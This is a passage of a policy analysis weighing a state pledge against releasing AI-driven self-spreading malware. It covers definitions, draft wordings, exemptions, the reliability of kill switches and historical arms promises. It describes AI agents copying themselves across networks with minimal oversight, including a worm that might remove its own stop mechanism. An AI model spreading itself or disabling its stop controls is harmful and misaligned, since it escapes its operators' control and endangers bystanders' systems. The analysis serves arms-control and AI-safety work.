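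A government would need to word the pledge so that it did not weaken existing law. If it promised only to forgo AI-driven worms, others might infer that it considered conventional worms acceptable, even indiscriminate ones. It could prevent this by stating that the pledge adds to its existing legal duties rather than replacing them.

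## How could the banned weapon be defined?

The pledge bans malware that spreads by itself, selects its own targets, adapts its attacks, and does all this without human direction. Each element is a matter of degree, so a government drafting the pledge would have to decide where each one begins.

Diplomats face similar questions about autonomous weapons. In September 2026, countries agreed in Geneva on a text that defines such weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, they gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreed definition leaves out most worms, but the negotiators' drafts deal with several problems that a pledge on worms would also face.

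Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a definition of a man-made object should above all be useful, because technology keeps changing and no definition will stay complete. For this pledge, a useful definition would let the state's own officers tell, before releasing a weapon, whether it is banned.

### Spread inside one network or across many

Ordinary intruders who have broken into a company often install their tools on a second computer to reach a third. A worm differs because each copy can start the next one without a person's help. The ban should apply to malware with this ability, however far it had spread when somebody found it. Lundgren and Wood point out that a definition based on what a weapon "can" do may leave out a broken weapon, so they add the words "if properly functioning". With that addition, a worm that a bug stopped at its second machine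 would still count as a worm.

A government might want to exempt malware that stays inside one network, because people chose that network as the target. But networks have no agreed boundary, and those of multinational companies cross borders, which helped NotPetya spread between countries. It would be better to base the exemption on the organisation that owns the machines, since an officer can approve an organisation by name. But Maersk's Ukrainian office and its headquarters belonged to the same group, so the approval would have to specify which part of an organisation it covers.

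The definition should also cover any code that the malware leaves behind to continue the attack, even if that code isn't an exact copy of the malware. In Anthropic's test on eight machines, the AI model that directed the operation installed a different, smaller model on each one. A ban on malware that copies itself exactly would not cover this.

### A list of targets or a rule for choosing them

A worm's "target" can mean a machine it enters or a machine it damages. Stuxnet's makers decided precisely what it would damage, but nobody chose the roughly 100,000 machines it entered. If the pledge did not define the term, a state could release a similar AI-driven worm and claim that people had selected the target. The pledge should therefore count every machine the malware enters as a target.

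A fixed list of machines leaves the malware little to decide, but a rule can leave it a great deal. Consider three instructions:

- Attack these 40 addresses.
- Attack every computer that runs a certain accounting program.
- Attack whatever supports the enemy's air defences.

An officer can check 40 addresses before approving them as targets. The rule about accounting software is just as precise, but the officer who approves it does not know whom it will hit. The instruction about air defences leaves the malware to judge which systems fit.

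In two recent texts, a weapon can count as autonomous even if a human gives it narrow instructions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, says that a system can still qualify if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as one that selects targets from a set and chooses its own actions against them, without real-time human approval of each engagement. A state supplies this set of targets when it authorises the weapon.

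A reasonable test for the pledge is whether the state could have listed every target machine before release. If it could, and the malware cannot spread beyond that list, people selected the targets. The list would also need an early expiry date, because internet addresses change owners.

NotPetya's makers had the information to make such a list. Kaminska and colleagues report that the back door in M.E.Doc collected the official identification number of each organisation that used the program. The attackers could tell whose network they were in, but the worm did not use that information to spare anyone.

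### Stored exploits or new attack methods

A worm that carries 20 exploits and a fixed rule for choosing among them responds to what it finds only in ways its makers decided in advance, whereas a worm with an AI model may choose in ways that nobody decided. Vignard asked in 2017 at what point an "automated" response to a cyber threat becomes autonomous, and identified machine learning as the distinguishing feature. But the presence of a model is a poor test of autonomy on its own, because the model might only do something trivial, such as translating a ransom note.

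A better test would be whether people decided, before release, which method the malware would use in which circumstances. The ban would then cover the worm with 20 exploits if a model chose which exploit to use, but not if the worm followed a fixed rule.

The Toronto worm shows why the test should not depend on whether the methods are new. Guan and colleagues' software gave the model guidance on known techniques when it needed it, sometimes including the specific form of an exploit, and the model then worked out the attack. If the pledge exempted stored methods, a state could argue that such a worm only retrieved them.

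Stored methods can also produce more attacks than anyone could review, even if a worm's makers could in principle list them all. For example, a worm that has 100 techniques and uses three different ones in sequence has 100 × 99 × 98, or 970,200, possible sequences.

Lundgren and Wood criticise a stricter definition by the philosophers Taddeo and Blanchard, under which an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal states and exert physical force. The physical force requirement would exclude nearly all malware. Lundgren and Wood also argue that any definition that requires a weapon to learn during use describes something that could never pass a legal review, and so settles the debate in advance. A pledge based on such a definition would commit states to little that the law did not already require. It might also fail to cover the Toronto worm, which adapted by keeping notes and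 reading documents rather than by retraining its model.

### Approval at launch or at each step

Because every worm has a human who launches it, only decisions after release count as human direction. The US Department of Defense takes the same approach to autonomous weapons. Its definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers a weapon that selects and engages targets "once activated" without further intervention by an operator. It includes weapons that operators can override but that can attack without their input, so supervision alone does not count as direction.

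Nayak and colleagues exclude a system from their definition only if a person authorises each action against each target. This demanding standard for human control is workable for an intrusion into one company, but not for a large worm. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of 20,000 machines would need about 56 hours and would learn almost nothing about any of them. Türkiye has resisted such a standard for weapons in general. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate says that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

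There are many degrees between these positions. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, notes that researchers generally regard autonomy as a spectrum and that there is no accepted benchmark for when a weapon is fully autonomous. A pledge still needs a cut-off, such as the one suggested in the table.

| What a person does after release | Human direction? |
|---|---|
| Approves each machine | Yes |
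| Approves each organisation, after seeing what the malware has found there | Yes |
| Renews the malware's permission every day, without deciding where it goes | No |
| Watches, and can stop it | No |
| Nothing | No |

Requiring an officer to approve each organisation the malware enters is the least demanding form of human control that still lets a person decide where it spreads. The approval would be meaningful only if the malware could not proceed until the officer answered, and the officer had enough time and information to refuse.

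The absence of a watching operator does not prove that software made the decisions. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation, kept access to some American infrastructure for at least five years. Nayak and colleagues class it as autonomous, arguing that no operator could review a set of targets continuously for that long. But an intruder can leave a back door unused for years without delegating any choice to software. Nayak and colleagues exclude SolarWinds because people directed it, and it is not obvious that Volt Typhoon should be classed differently.

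### Three draft wordings

The following drafts are illustrations, and no state has proposed them.

- **Narrow:** "We will not release malware that spreads by itself, selects the machines it enters and uses an AI model to adapt its attacks, unless a person directs it after release."
- **Middle:** "We will not release malware that spreads by itself, whatever technique it uses, unless we can confine its spread and stop it at any time."
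- **Broad:** "We will not release any code that spreads by itself."

The table applies them to six cases, on the assumption that a state released each one into other people's networks.

| Case | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Allowed, because it used no AI model | Banned, because its makers could not confine it | Banned |
| NotPetya | Allowed, because it used no AI model | Banned, because its makers could neither confine nor stop it | Banned |
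| WannaCry | Allowed, because it used no AI model | Banned, because its accidental switch did not work everywhere | Banned |
| Toronto prototype | Banned | Banned, because its safeguards were part of the laboratory | Banned |
| AI agent that operators steer inside one network | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless it copies itself |
| Worm released to patch machines | Allowed if conventional, disputed if AI-driven | Disputed | Banned |

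The narrow wording, which is the pledge as described so far, would let Russia release NotPetya again, unchanged. It would also allow Stuxnet and WannaCry, so it would not have prevented any of the state-built worms examined here.

Britain once adopted a definition with a similar weakness. In 2017 its Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as those "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry chose such a strict definition so that it could reject autonomous weapons without giving anything up. Britain has since relaxed the definition. The narrow wording on worms at least covers something that already exists, the Toronto prototype. But each added condition also gives states a way to avoid the ban. For example, a state could have an AI model write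 thousands of exploits in a laboratory, then release a worm that carried only those exploits and a fixed rule for using them.

The middle wording drops the conditions about AI and bases the ban on whether the state controls the spread. Kaminska and colleagues quote a similar statement made after NotPetya by Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, who condemned "any malware that propagates recklessly, without bounds". This wording covers the worst worm on record. It also covers Stuxnet, whose makers took considerable care, so a government that regards Stuxnet as a success would find it much harder to accept. The wording also depends on two requirements, "confine" and "stop", that are hard to meet.

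The broad wording is the easiest to apply because it requires no judgment about AI, targets or control. But it would ban ordinary tools that install software across an organisation's own computers, unless it made an exception for tools used with the owner's permission. It would forbid an agent from copying itself to a second machine even when an operator had approved that step. It would also rule out using a well-confined worm against an isolated military network, where a self-spreading weapon may be the only kind that works.

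### Worms that repair machines

A patching worm breaks into computers to fix them. The best-known example is Welchia, which an unknown author released in August 2003. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, a worm then spreading widely. Welchia removed Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and had a built-in expiry date. But its search for new machines created so much traffic that it disrupted many networks.

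A government that released a worm to patch computers might deny that it was malware. The narrow and middle wordings would not settle the dispute, because both use that word. They could avoid it by referring instead to "software that enters computers without their owners' permission". The owner's permission matters because a patch can stop a hospital's equipment from working, just as an attack can, and usually only the owner knows which machines cannot safely restart.

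Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own prototype to find and patch flaws. Used with the owner's permission, it would be a defensive tool that none of the drafts should prohibit. Released across the internet, the same tool would be an AI-driven worm with a good purpose, and it could spread just as far beyond its makers' control as a malicious one.

### Allowing spread within limits

A state could permit worms that stay within fixed limits, as Adams and colleagues recommended in 2021. The UN experts' draft lists comparable limits for autonomous weapons, though all of them are harder to enforce on worms. The draft includes limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. A weapon should also not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and either operators should be able to deactivate it in time or it should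 deactivate itself.

**Geography.** A worm can estimate where a machine is from its internet address or language settings, but neither is reliable. Staff abroad may connect through their head office, and a company in one country may keep its data in another. A rule confining NotPetya to Ukrainian addresses might have spared Maersk's offices elsewhere, but it would still have allowed the worm to destroy civilian machines in Ukraine.

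**Number of generations.** The attackers infect one machine, that machine infects the first generation, the first generation infects the second, and so on. A worm that stops after five generations can reach at most 364 machines (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243) if each machine infects at most three others, and 111,111 if each infects at most ten. A limit on generations therefore does little to contain a worm without a limit on how many machines each copy may infect. Stuxnet limited infections from each USB stick but had no limit on generations.

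**Expiry date.** An expiry date stops the weapon even on a machine that no signal can reach, provided the machine's clock is right. But it does not limit what the weapon does before then. NotPetya did most of its damage so quickly that an expiry date a week after release would have saved few of its victims.

**Remote stop.** A stop signal lets a person react to events, but only while the worm can receive it. When Nayak and colleagues score human control, they give a weapon only half marks for override if its operators must use a channel that may be unavailable. A safer worm would stop whenever it failed to receive fresh permission, so a blocked channel would end the attack. But it would be useless on an isolated network, where a state has the best reason to use a worm.

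The operators must also be willing to use the stop mechanism. Kaminska and colleagues note that Stuxnet's makers left it on machines outside the target, although they could most likely have deleted it. Langner thought the makers had much less control than that. Either way, a pledge that only required a worm to have a stop mechanism would not oblige anyone to use it.

### How reliable would the stop have to be?

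Suppose a worm has reached 20,000 machines when its operators decide to end the attack. Each copy's stop mechanism fails with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others. Any one copy therefore stops with probability 0.9999, and all of them stop with probability 0.9999^20,000, or about 14 percent. The chance that at least one copy escapes is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 0.86, or about 86 percent.

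On average, two copies would keep running, and one may be enough to restart the outbreak. If infections doubled every week, a single copy would become more than 20,000 within 15 weeks.

To reduce the chance of any escape to 1 percent, the state would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2 million. By the rule used earlier for testing an AI model's judgment, reviewers would need about 6 million trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident of that rate. Limiting the number of copies would help far more. With 20 copies, about as many as the Toronto worm made in a typical run, the original failure rate gives a 0.2 percent chance that any escape.

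This calculation assumes that copies fail independently, but they share code and surroundings, so they often fail together. Firewalls disabled WannaCry's switch across whole networks, and Iran's block on Stuxnet's servers cut off copies throughout the country at once. The table keeps each copy's failure rate at 1 in 10,000 but changes how the failures are connected.

| How the stop fails | Chance that any copy escapes | Number that escape, if any do |
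|---|---|---|
| Each copy fails separately | 86% | Usually one to four |
| Copies on the same network fail together (200 networks with 100 copies each) | 2% | Usually 100 |
| All copies fail together | 0.01% | 20,000 |

The average number of escaped copies is two in every row, so a government that judged its worm by the average would not notice the difference between the rows. Assuming independence makes some failure look almost certain, but it hides the small chance that no copy stops.

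The calculation also assumes a fixed failure rate, which is doubtful for an AI-driven worm. The Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code. If one copy removed its stop mechanism and passed on the change, its descendants would keep spreading after the stop signal had halted the others. The number of escaped copies would then depend on how early the change occurred, which could not be predicted by testing individual copies.

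A state could still reasonably permit a conventional worm that was small, short-lived and confined to machines the state had listed, but it would have much less reason to trust those limits in an AI-driven worm.

### Exemption for espionage

Intelligence agencies would probably ask for an exemption for spying. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), by the European think tank Interface, observes that states largely accept peacetime political espionage, even if they dislike it. On that view, a worm that only copies documents does nothing that governments have agreed to forbid.

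Spying and sabotage can be hard to tell apart early in an operation. Adams and colleagues explain that operators often use the same techniques and tools to enter a network and move through it for either purpose. The difference may appear only when they start to steal or destroy data. Interface adds that operators can switch purposes during an operation, and that some malware is modular, so they can add a data-wiping function later. A state could therefore release a worm under the espionage exemption and add a destructive payload once it had spread.

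Lundgren and Wood identify the same problem in definitions that depend on the purpose of a deployment. Under such a definition, an autonomous drone armed with missiles would stop being an autonomous weapon when its operators sent it to take photographs, and become one again if they changed its orders in flight. They conclude that how a weapon is classified should not depend on the purpose of its mission.

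An espionage exemption would also fail to account for the harm a worm can do just by spreading. Without one, agencies could still spy through intrusions that people steer, or with malware that does not spread. The SolarWinds hack reached major government departments this way. Agencies would lose only the ability to spy with a worm that nobody directs. A state unwilling to give that up should say so openly and make a narrower promise.

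### Exemption for defence

An exemption for defence is easier to justify, because attacks may move faster than people can respond. Nayak and colleagues point out that autonomous defences often lack a real-time override for this reason. However, every government system they found in public sources only detects threats and alerts an analyst, who decides what to do. There is little public evidence that current defences need such an exemption.

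"Defence" can also cover attacks on other people's computers. Vignard reports Edward Snowden's allegation that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a program that might automatically strike back at the source of an attack. The apparent source is often an innocent owner's hijacked machine, and Snowden warned that an error could lead to an accidental war. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, machines repaired flaws in their own software while looking for weaknesses in their opponents'. The two tasks require much the same skill, so a state could not tell a defensive worm from an offensive one by its abilities.

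Interface suggests that states may sometimes be justified in disabling a poorly controlled worm before it takes full effect. A general exemption for defence would let a government release a second worm to find and disable the first, and bystanders' machines would then be infected with both.

The exemption should depend on permission, not motive. A state could use self-spreading tools on its own networks and on those whose owners had agreed. Nayak and colleagues set a similar limit in their example of an acceptable defensive system, which may not disrupt or destroy anything outside the state's own networks. Under a permission rule, a ministry could let an AI agent patch the ministry's computers, but Welchia, a worm that patched computers without their owners' permission, would be banned.

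### Exemption for research

Because the pledge covers only release, laboratories need no exemption to build and test worms. But the state must define release, and a sensible definition would be the moment when the malware can reach a machine whose owner has not agreed to take part. The pledge would then permit the Toronto experiment but not a "field test" on the open internet.

A looser exemption would be dangerous, because a worm does the same harm whether its makers call it a weapon or an experiment. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that he said was not meant to do damage, but it copied itself far more often than he expected and disabled thousands of computers.

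The UN experts' draft sets a stricter rule for weapons that cannot be used lawfully. States could keep them only for training and developing countermeasures, in the smallest quantity necessary, and would have to destroy them afterwards. A government could add this rule to its pledge to reassure others about its stockpile. The quantity limit would barely limit a state's capability, though, because extra stored copies of a worm don't make it more useful.

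The definition of release should also cover accidents, as the Leiden norm against indiscriminate damage does. Otherwise a state could evade the pledge by claiming that a worm it deployed had leaked from a laboratory.

### Definitions by design and by effect

All three drafts define the banned weapon by what the malware can do. A state could instead define it by its effects, and promise not to release malware that causes a certain kind or amount of harm.

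Interface uses both approaches. It proposes seven "red flags" for irresponsible cyber operations below the threshold of armed conflict, based on 34 interviews and a workshop. One is defined by effect and covers any injury or death, whatever the operators intended, including indirect harm such as deaths after a power cut in winter. Another is loss of operational control. Its main technical example, self-spreading malware without reliable kill switches, is close to the middle wording.

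A definition based on the weapon's effects would cover NotPetya without any argument about AI or adaptation, and it would remain valid as technology changed. But an officer cannot know the effects of a worm before releasing it, so luck may decide whether the state has kept its promise. WannaCry would have infected millions more machines with the same code if a researcher had not registered a web address.

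A definition based on effects also needs a threshold, and governments set different ones. France counts a cyber operation in wartime as an attack if it stops a system from providing its service, even temporarily, which is a lower threshold than the *Tallinn Manual*'s. A rule based on the type of victim also has gaps. Interface points out that German law designates only some hospitals as critical infrastructure, so an attack on a smaller hospital might not break a norm that protects critical infrastructure.

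A definition based on a weapon's design lets reviewers decide before release whether the weapon is banned. It can also be fairer to a careful state, because it does not hold the state responsible for events that no reasonable review could have foreseen. But reviewers may approve a worm that later does great harm, and makers can redesign a weapon to fall just outside the wording.

Nayak and colleagues try to make judgments about design more exact by scoring human control from 0 to 1, according to how well a state can understand, predict, override and audit a weapon, and how much time it has to intervene. Stuxnet gets 0.44, NotPetya 0.23 and WannaCry 0.20, while an imaginary, well-supervised defensive system gets 0.91. They call their scores and weights illustrative, and the scoring is not always consistent. A weapon with no means of being stopped should get 0 for override, but they give NotPetya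 0.29 while saying it had no built-in abort. When three copies of an AI model applied the scale separately, they gave the imaginary system 0.80 to 0.82, below the 0.875 it would need to pass against largely civilian targets. Such scores might help a government compare its own designs, but a public promise that depended on them would be open to constant dispute.

A state could combine the two approaches by promising not to release a certain design and also setting a limit on effects. It might count it as a breach if its malware entered more than ten organisations that no person had approved, even if its reviewers had cleared the weapon. Added to the narrow wording, this clause would cover an AI-driven worm whose supposed human direction had failed. It would cover another NotPetya only if the state also applied it to conventional worms.

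## Why would a state make the pledge, and would it keep it?

A government has little reason to give up a useful weapon just because others want it to. *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2017) lists three reasons states limit themselves anyway: fear of the consequences, concern for their reputation abroad, and political pressure at home. For self-spreading malware, fear is probably the strongest reason, because a worm can hurt the state that releases it.

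### Reasons to give up the weapon

Russia's own companies were among NotPetya's victims, and Halstead and Righetti think this may partly explain why Russia has released no worm since. There is at least one possible exception. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, the antivirus company ESET found a worm there, HermeticWizard, that carried a data-wiping program. ESET did not say who was responsible. The worm spread only within local networks, so whoever built it may have learned from NotPetya.

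A state that releases a conventional worm can protect its own computers first, because it knows which flaws the worm uses, but it cannot do this for an AI-driven worm that looks for new ways in. The state would have to rely on a list of exempt machines built into the worm, or on having better defences than everyone else. A rich country with millions of connected machines has the most to lose. North Korea has little equipment exposed to the internet, but its worms could still hit China, which accounts for most of its trade.

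A released worm also leaves a copy of itself on every machine it infects, where a rival can study it. The Shadow Brokers had to obtain the NSA's exploits before leaking them, whereas a worm's victims receive the code directly. If an AI-driven worm ran on an open-weight model, a rival would learn nothing from the model. The software that guides the model would be more valuable, and Guan and colleagues attributed their worm's success mostly to that software.

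Worms also spoil operations that depend on secrecy. The criminals behind Conficker, a worm that infected about ten million machines, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted so much attention. Intelligence agencies have more to lose, since an exploit good enough for a worm could instead support quiet espionage, which other states largely tolerate.

North Korea's experience suggests that targeted attacks also pay better. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, partly because of errors in the code. Halstead and Righetti compare this with the proceeds of two targeted attacks: $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange.

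A state that already prefers precise operations would give up little by making the pledge. Nye cites research by Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who found that leaders at war have several times chosen conventional weapons over cyber weapons because the effects of conventional weapons were easier to predict.

### How willing are states to release worms?

Halstead and Righetti examined 17 major worms that appeared between 1999 and 2017. States released only two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, though the dataset excludes Stuxnet because it did too little damage to qualify. Individual hackers probably released most of the early worms, some for money and others to cause destruction or show off their skill. Only four of the 17 destroyed or encrypted data.

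Cyber security experts and experienced forecasters estimated how likely it was that at least one attacker of each type would release a data-damaging worm within a year, assuming it was able to. The table gives their median estimates.

| Type of attacker | Authors | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hobbyist | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| One professional hacker | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
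| Team of 100 state-level hackers | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Team of 1,000 state-level hackers | 3% | 35% | 5% |

By every median estimate, some individual hacker would very probably be willing, but the medians differ widely for the most capable states. Individual answers varied even more, from close to 0 to more than 60 percent for every type of attacker. The gap between the medians also matters more over time. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the authors' 3 percent would mean a 26 percent chance of at least one willing state within ten years, the forecasters' 5 percent would mean a 40 percent chance, and the experts' 35 percent would make it almost certain.

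Only four experts answered this question, so their median could easily have been very different. The authors' estimate also rests on little data. They count one such attack by a top-tier state in 26 years, NotPetya, which gives about 4 percent a year. They also calculate it by multiplying the yearly risk of war between top-tier states, 0.4 to 4 percent, by a 20 to 50 percent chance that one side would use a worm. That gives 0.1 to 2 percent, but it leaves out wars between a major power and a weaker neighbour, the kind that produced NotPetya.

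None of these figures covers worms that only spy, which the pledge would also ban. If the paper is right, most capable states would give up little by making the pledge, because they rarely want to release a destructive worm. The pledge would be harder to keep if the experts are right, because states would be much more likely to want what it bans.

### What would a state give up?

A state that made the pledge would lose the most against targets with no outside connection, where operators cannot steer malware, as Stuxnet's makers found. It could still use a conventional worm with a fixed check for its target, at least under the narrow wording of the pledge. It could also send an AI agent after a list of machines that people had approved in advance. But neither option would work well in a network the state had been unable to map, where it would have to rely on human agents or give up the operation.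 Governments that expect to attack such networks have a real reason to refuse the pledge.

A shortage of skilled people gives states another reason to want autonomy. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, an article based on a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites Jon Bateman's finding that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became much cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion. The attackers had used up their prepared tools and turned to easier targets. AI agents could work through an entire sector at once. The article concludes that states are unlikely to accept a blanket ban on highly autonomous agents, but the pledge is much narrower. It would let a state run many AI agents at once, as long as either they did not spread by themselves or a person approved each organisation they entered. Those approvals would slow a large campaign, but they would also let a person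 pause or redirect it. The article gives this kind of human control as one reason cyber operations between rivals have rarely escalated.

Rivals may not make the same promise. The Dutch defence minister called this problem a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by refusing restraint, whatever the other does. Worms fit that description only if a state's military or intelligence gain from releasing one is larger than the harm to itself from damage at home, lost exploits and diplomatic trouble. If the harm is larger, the state does better not to release the worm even if its rival has one, because a worm is not a defence against another worm. The pledge leaves a state worse off only when the gain is larger, and then by the difference between the two. For most states the gain would seldom be larger outside a war, but in a war the difference could be large.

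Having a worm might still discourage a rival from using one first, so a state that gives up worms may lose a deterrent. Nye attributes the absence of chemical and biological warfare in the Second World War to fear of retaliation, although a 1925 treaty had already banned the use of both. He also notes that President Eisenhower refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first, because uncertainty about their use helped deter the larger Soviet conventional forces.

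A state that makes the pledge can still retaliate with other weapons, including other cyber weapons. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) says that American responses will not be confined to cyberspace. Britain's National Cyber Force, which runs the country's offensive cyber operations, accepts there is little evidence that such operations do much to deter anyone. A worm is an especially weak deterrent if nobody knows that the state has one.

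The pledge would not bind criminals, and the survey's medians suggest that at least one individual hacker would release a worm if able to. To defend against criminals, a government needs patches, backups and police work, and its own worm would not help much with these.

Nye objects to the form of the promise. He thinks limits on cyber weapons should protect certain targets rather than prohibit certain code, because whether a program is a weapon depends on how people intend to use it. This is a strong argument against banning possession, but a weaker one against the pledge, which covers only release and does not depend on intent.

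### Three earlier promises

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research on them to defence. He said that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", a reason that would apply equally well to computer worms. The United States lost little military power because it still had nuclear weapons. It destroyed its biological stocks within a few years and turned part of its main biological weapons laboratory over to cancer research.

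Nixon's promise to give up biological weapons helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but the Soviet Union joined that treaty and secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, later a senior official in the programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that the Soviet side had not believed Nixon, even though the United States had closed buildings and destroyed weapons. A state that gave up worms would find it even harder to prove that it had done so, since it could delete its code and keep a copy.

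In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. The United States said it already refrained from this, so the agreement required more of China, which was then facing the threat of American sanctions.

There is good evidence that break-ins fell. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it believed were based in China and reported in 2016 that their successful intrusions had declined sharply. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding. FireEye also linked the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American measures, including criminal charges against Chinese officers. The groups may also have become harder to detect.

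Other evidence suggests that China did not keep to the understanding. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the summit, starting the day after it. In 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was by then well outside the terms of the agreement, although he also said that attacks had fallen dramatically after 2015. The promise may have helped reduce theft for a time, but it was probably not the only cause, and the effect did not last.

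The American promise of 2022 not to carry out destructive anti-satellite missile tests required the least sacrifice. The United States had already destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2008, and the promise left it free to go on developing the weapon. Other countries could easily detect a breach. More than 30 governments made the same promise within two years, and 155 countries voted for a UN resolution supporting it in December 2022. None of the three other countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile voted for the resolution. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

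| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Commercial cyber theft, 2015 | Anti-satellite tests, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was promised | The United States would give up the weapons, including their development | Neither country would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain | The United States would carry out no destructive missile tests |
| Cost | A weapons programme of doubtful military value | Little for the United States, more for China | Very little |
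| What outsiders could check | Some closures and destruction, but not secret work | Intrusions that victims noticed, but not always their purpose | Almost any breach |
| What followed | A treaty, and large-scale Soviet cheating | Fewer known intrusions for a time, then renewed American accusations | Many similar promises, but none from Russia, China or India |

The pledge on worms most closely resembles the United States' 1969 promise to give up biological weapons. Both concern a weapon that is hard to control, and outsiders can do little to check whether either is being kept. As far as is known, the United States has kept its 1969 promise for more than half a century, even though the Soviet Union cheated, because the US government had decided that it did not need the weapons. A government that gave up worms only in the hope that others would follow would have a much weaker reason to keep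 its word.

### What the four governments say and do

British policy comes closest to the pledge. The National Cyber Force's *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) says that British operations are "accountable, precise and calibrated", and that responsible states use capabilities they can predict and control. The Force's planners study the target's systems before and during an operation, and each proposal goes through several stages of approval. According to The Record's *UK says its offensive cyber operations are 'accountable, precise, and calibrated'*, Britain contrasts this approach with NotPetya and the hacking of Microsoft Exchange servers.

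An AI-driven worm that nobody directs would be hard to reconcile with these principles, but they do not prohibit one, and most of the detailed rules are secret. The force also says it generally does not acknowledge its operations, so outsiders would have little chance to check whether it kept a pledge. If its published account is accurate, Britain could probably make the pledge without changing much of what it does.

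American policy leans against such a pledge. The March 2026 strategy commits the United States to using the full range of offensive cyber operations and adopting AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption", and it sets no limit on self-spreading malware. The word "securely" leaves room for such a limit, but at least one Army programme seems to be moving away from having one.

*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command programme to develop AI agents that find and "neutralize" enemy computer systems. According to the project's web page, the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks with no outside connection (Markovic, 2026, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*). In one scenario shown to companies in June, operators load the agent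 onto a laptop, and it then finds other devices on the same network and makes copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC.

Operators could set what the agent attacks and where, but only before releasing it, and the agent would report back as little as possible. If it also adapted its methods to what it found, releasing it in this form would break the pledge, though developing it would not. It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool, and the Army could still add a requirement for human approval.

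Army leaders describe a more cautious approach. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that humans were still responsible for all risk and that the command had "not turned any agents loose" to take risks on their own, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. But he was discussing agents that search the military's own networks for intruders, and he did not promise that the command would keep this approach.

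China and Russia have published no comparable account of their offensive cyber operations. China was willing to pledge unilaterally in 1964 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, and in 2021 it called for human control over weapons that use AI. Neither position mentions malware, and China's conduct suggests a growing interest in automation. Just Security notes that the Chinese state-sponsored group exposed by Anthropic in 2025 used Anthropic's own AI to attack about 30 targets, despite the risk that the company would notice. People still directed that campaign, so it would not have broken the pledge.

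The principles that Russia's defence ministry published in 2011 for operations in "information space" stress preventing conflict and do not openly discuss attacks. Russia prefers a UN treaty, but it released NotPetya, so its public statements are a poor guide to what it will do. Britain therefore looks the most likely of the four governments to make the pledge, and it also seems to have the least to give up.

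### Making the promise believable

After a president or prime minister announces the pledge, the government would also have to write the ban into its military doctrine and issue standing orders to every military and intelligence agency that might release a worm, because a speech does not give cyber units specific instructions. The orders should also cover doubtful cases, such as an AI agent that copies itself but waits for approval before it enters another organisation. Just Security recommends that high-risk operations with very autonomous agents require approval from the top of the executive branch and a written risk assessment, as American covert action already does. This would leave a record of who had authorised an operation.

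Lawyers who already review new weapons could check each tool against the pledge's definition. They would need to look at each tool's intended use as well as its code, because the pledge might ban the same software only when it is used without human approval. Their reviews would reassure other countries more if someone outside the agency could examine them.

Ministers must approve British cyber operations. A parliamentary committee oversees the National Cyber Force, an independent commissioner reviews its use of some legal powers, and a special tribunal can hear complaints. Such a committee could inspect secret records each year and state publicly whether the government had kept the pledge. Foreign governments would still have to trust the committee, but a prime minister who wanted to break the pledge would have to deceive it or persuade it to keep quiet. A government with no independent legislature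 or courts could not offer this assurance.

The pledge should also cover private companies that work for the state. In August 2026 President Trump authorised a programme in which approved American companies can spy on foreign criminal groups and disrupt their computer systems. Under the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), officials must approve every operation in writing. A company that finds it has gone beyond its approval must stop and report this immediately. The government can also require a participating company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract.

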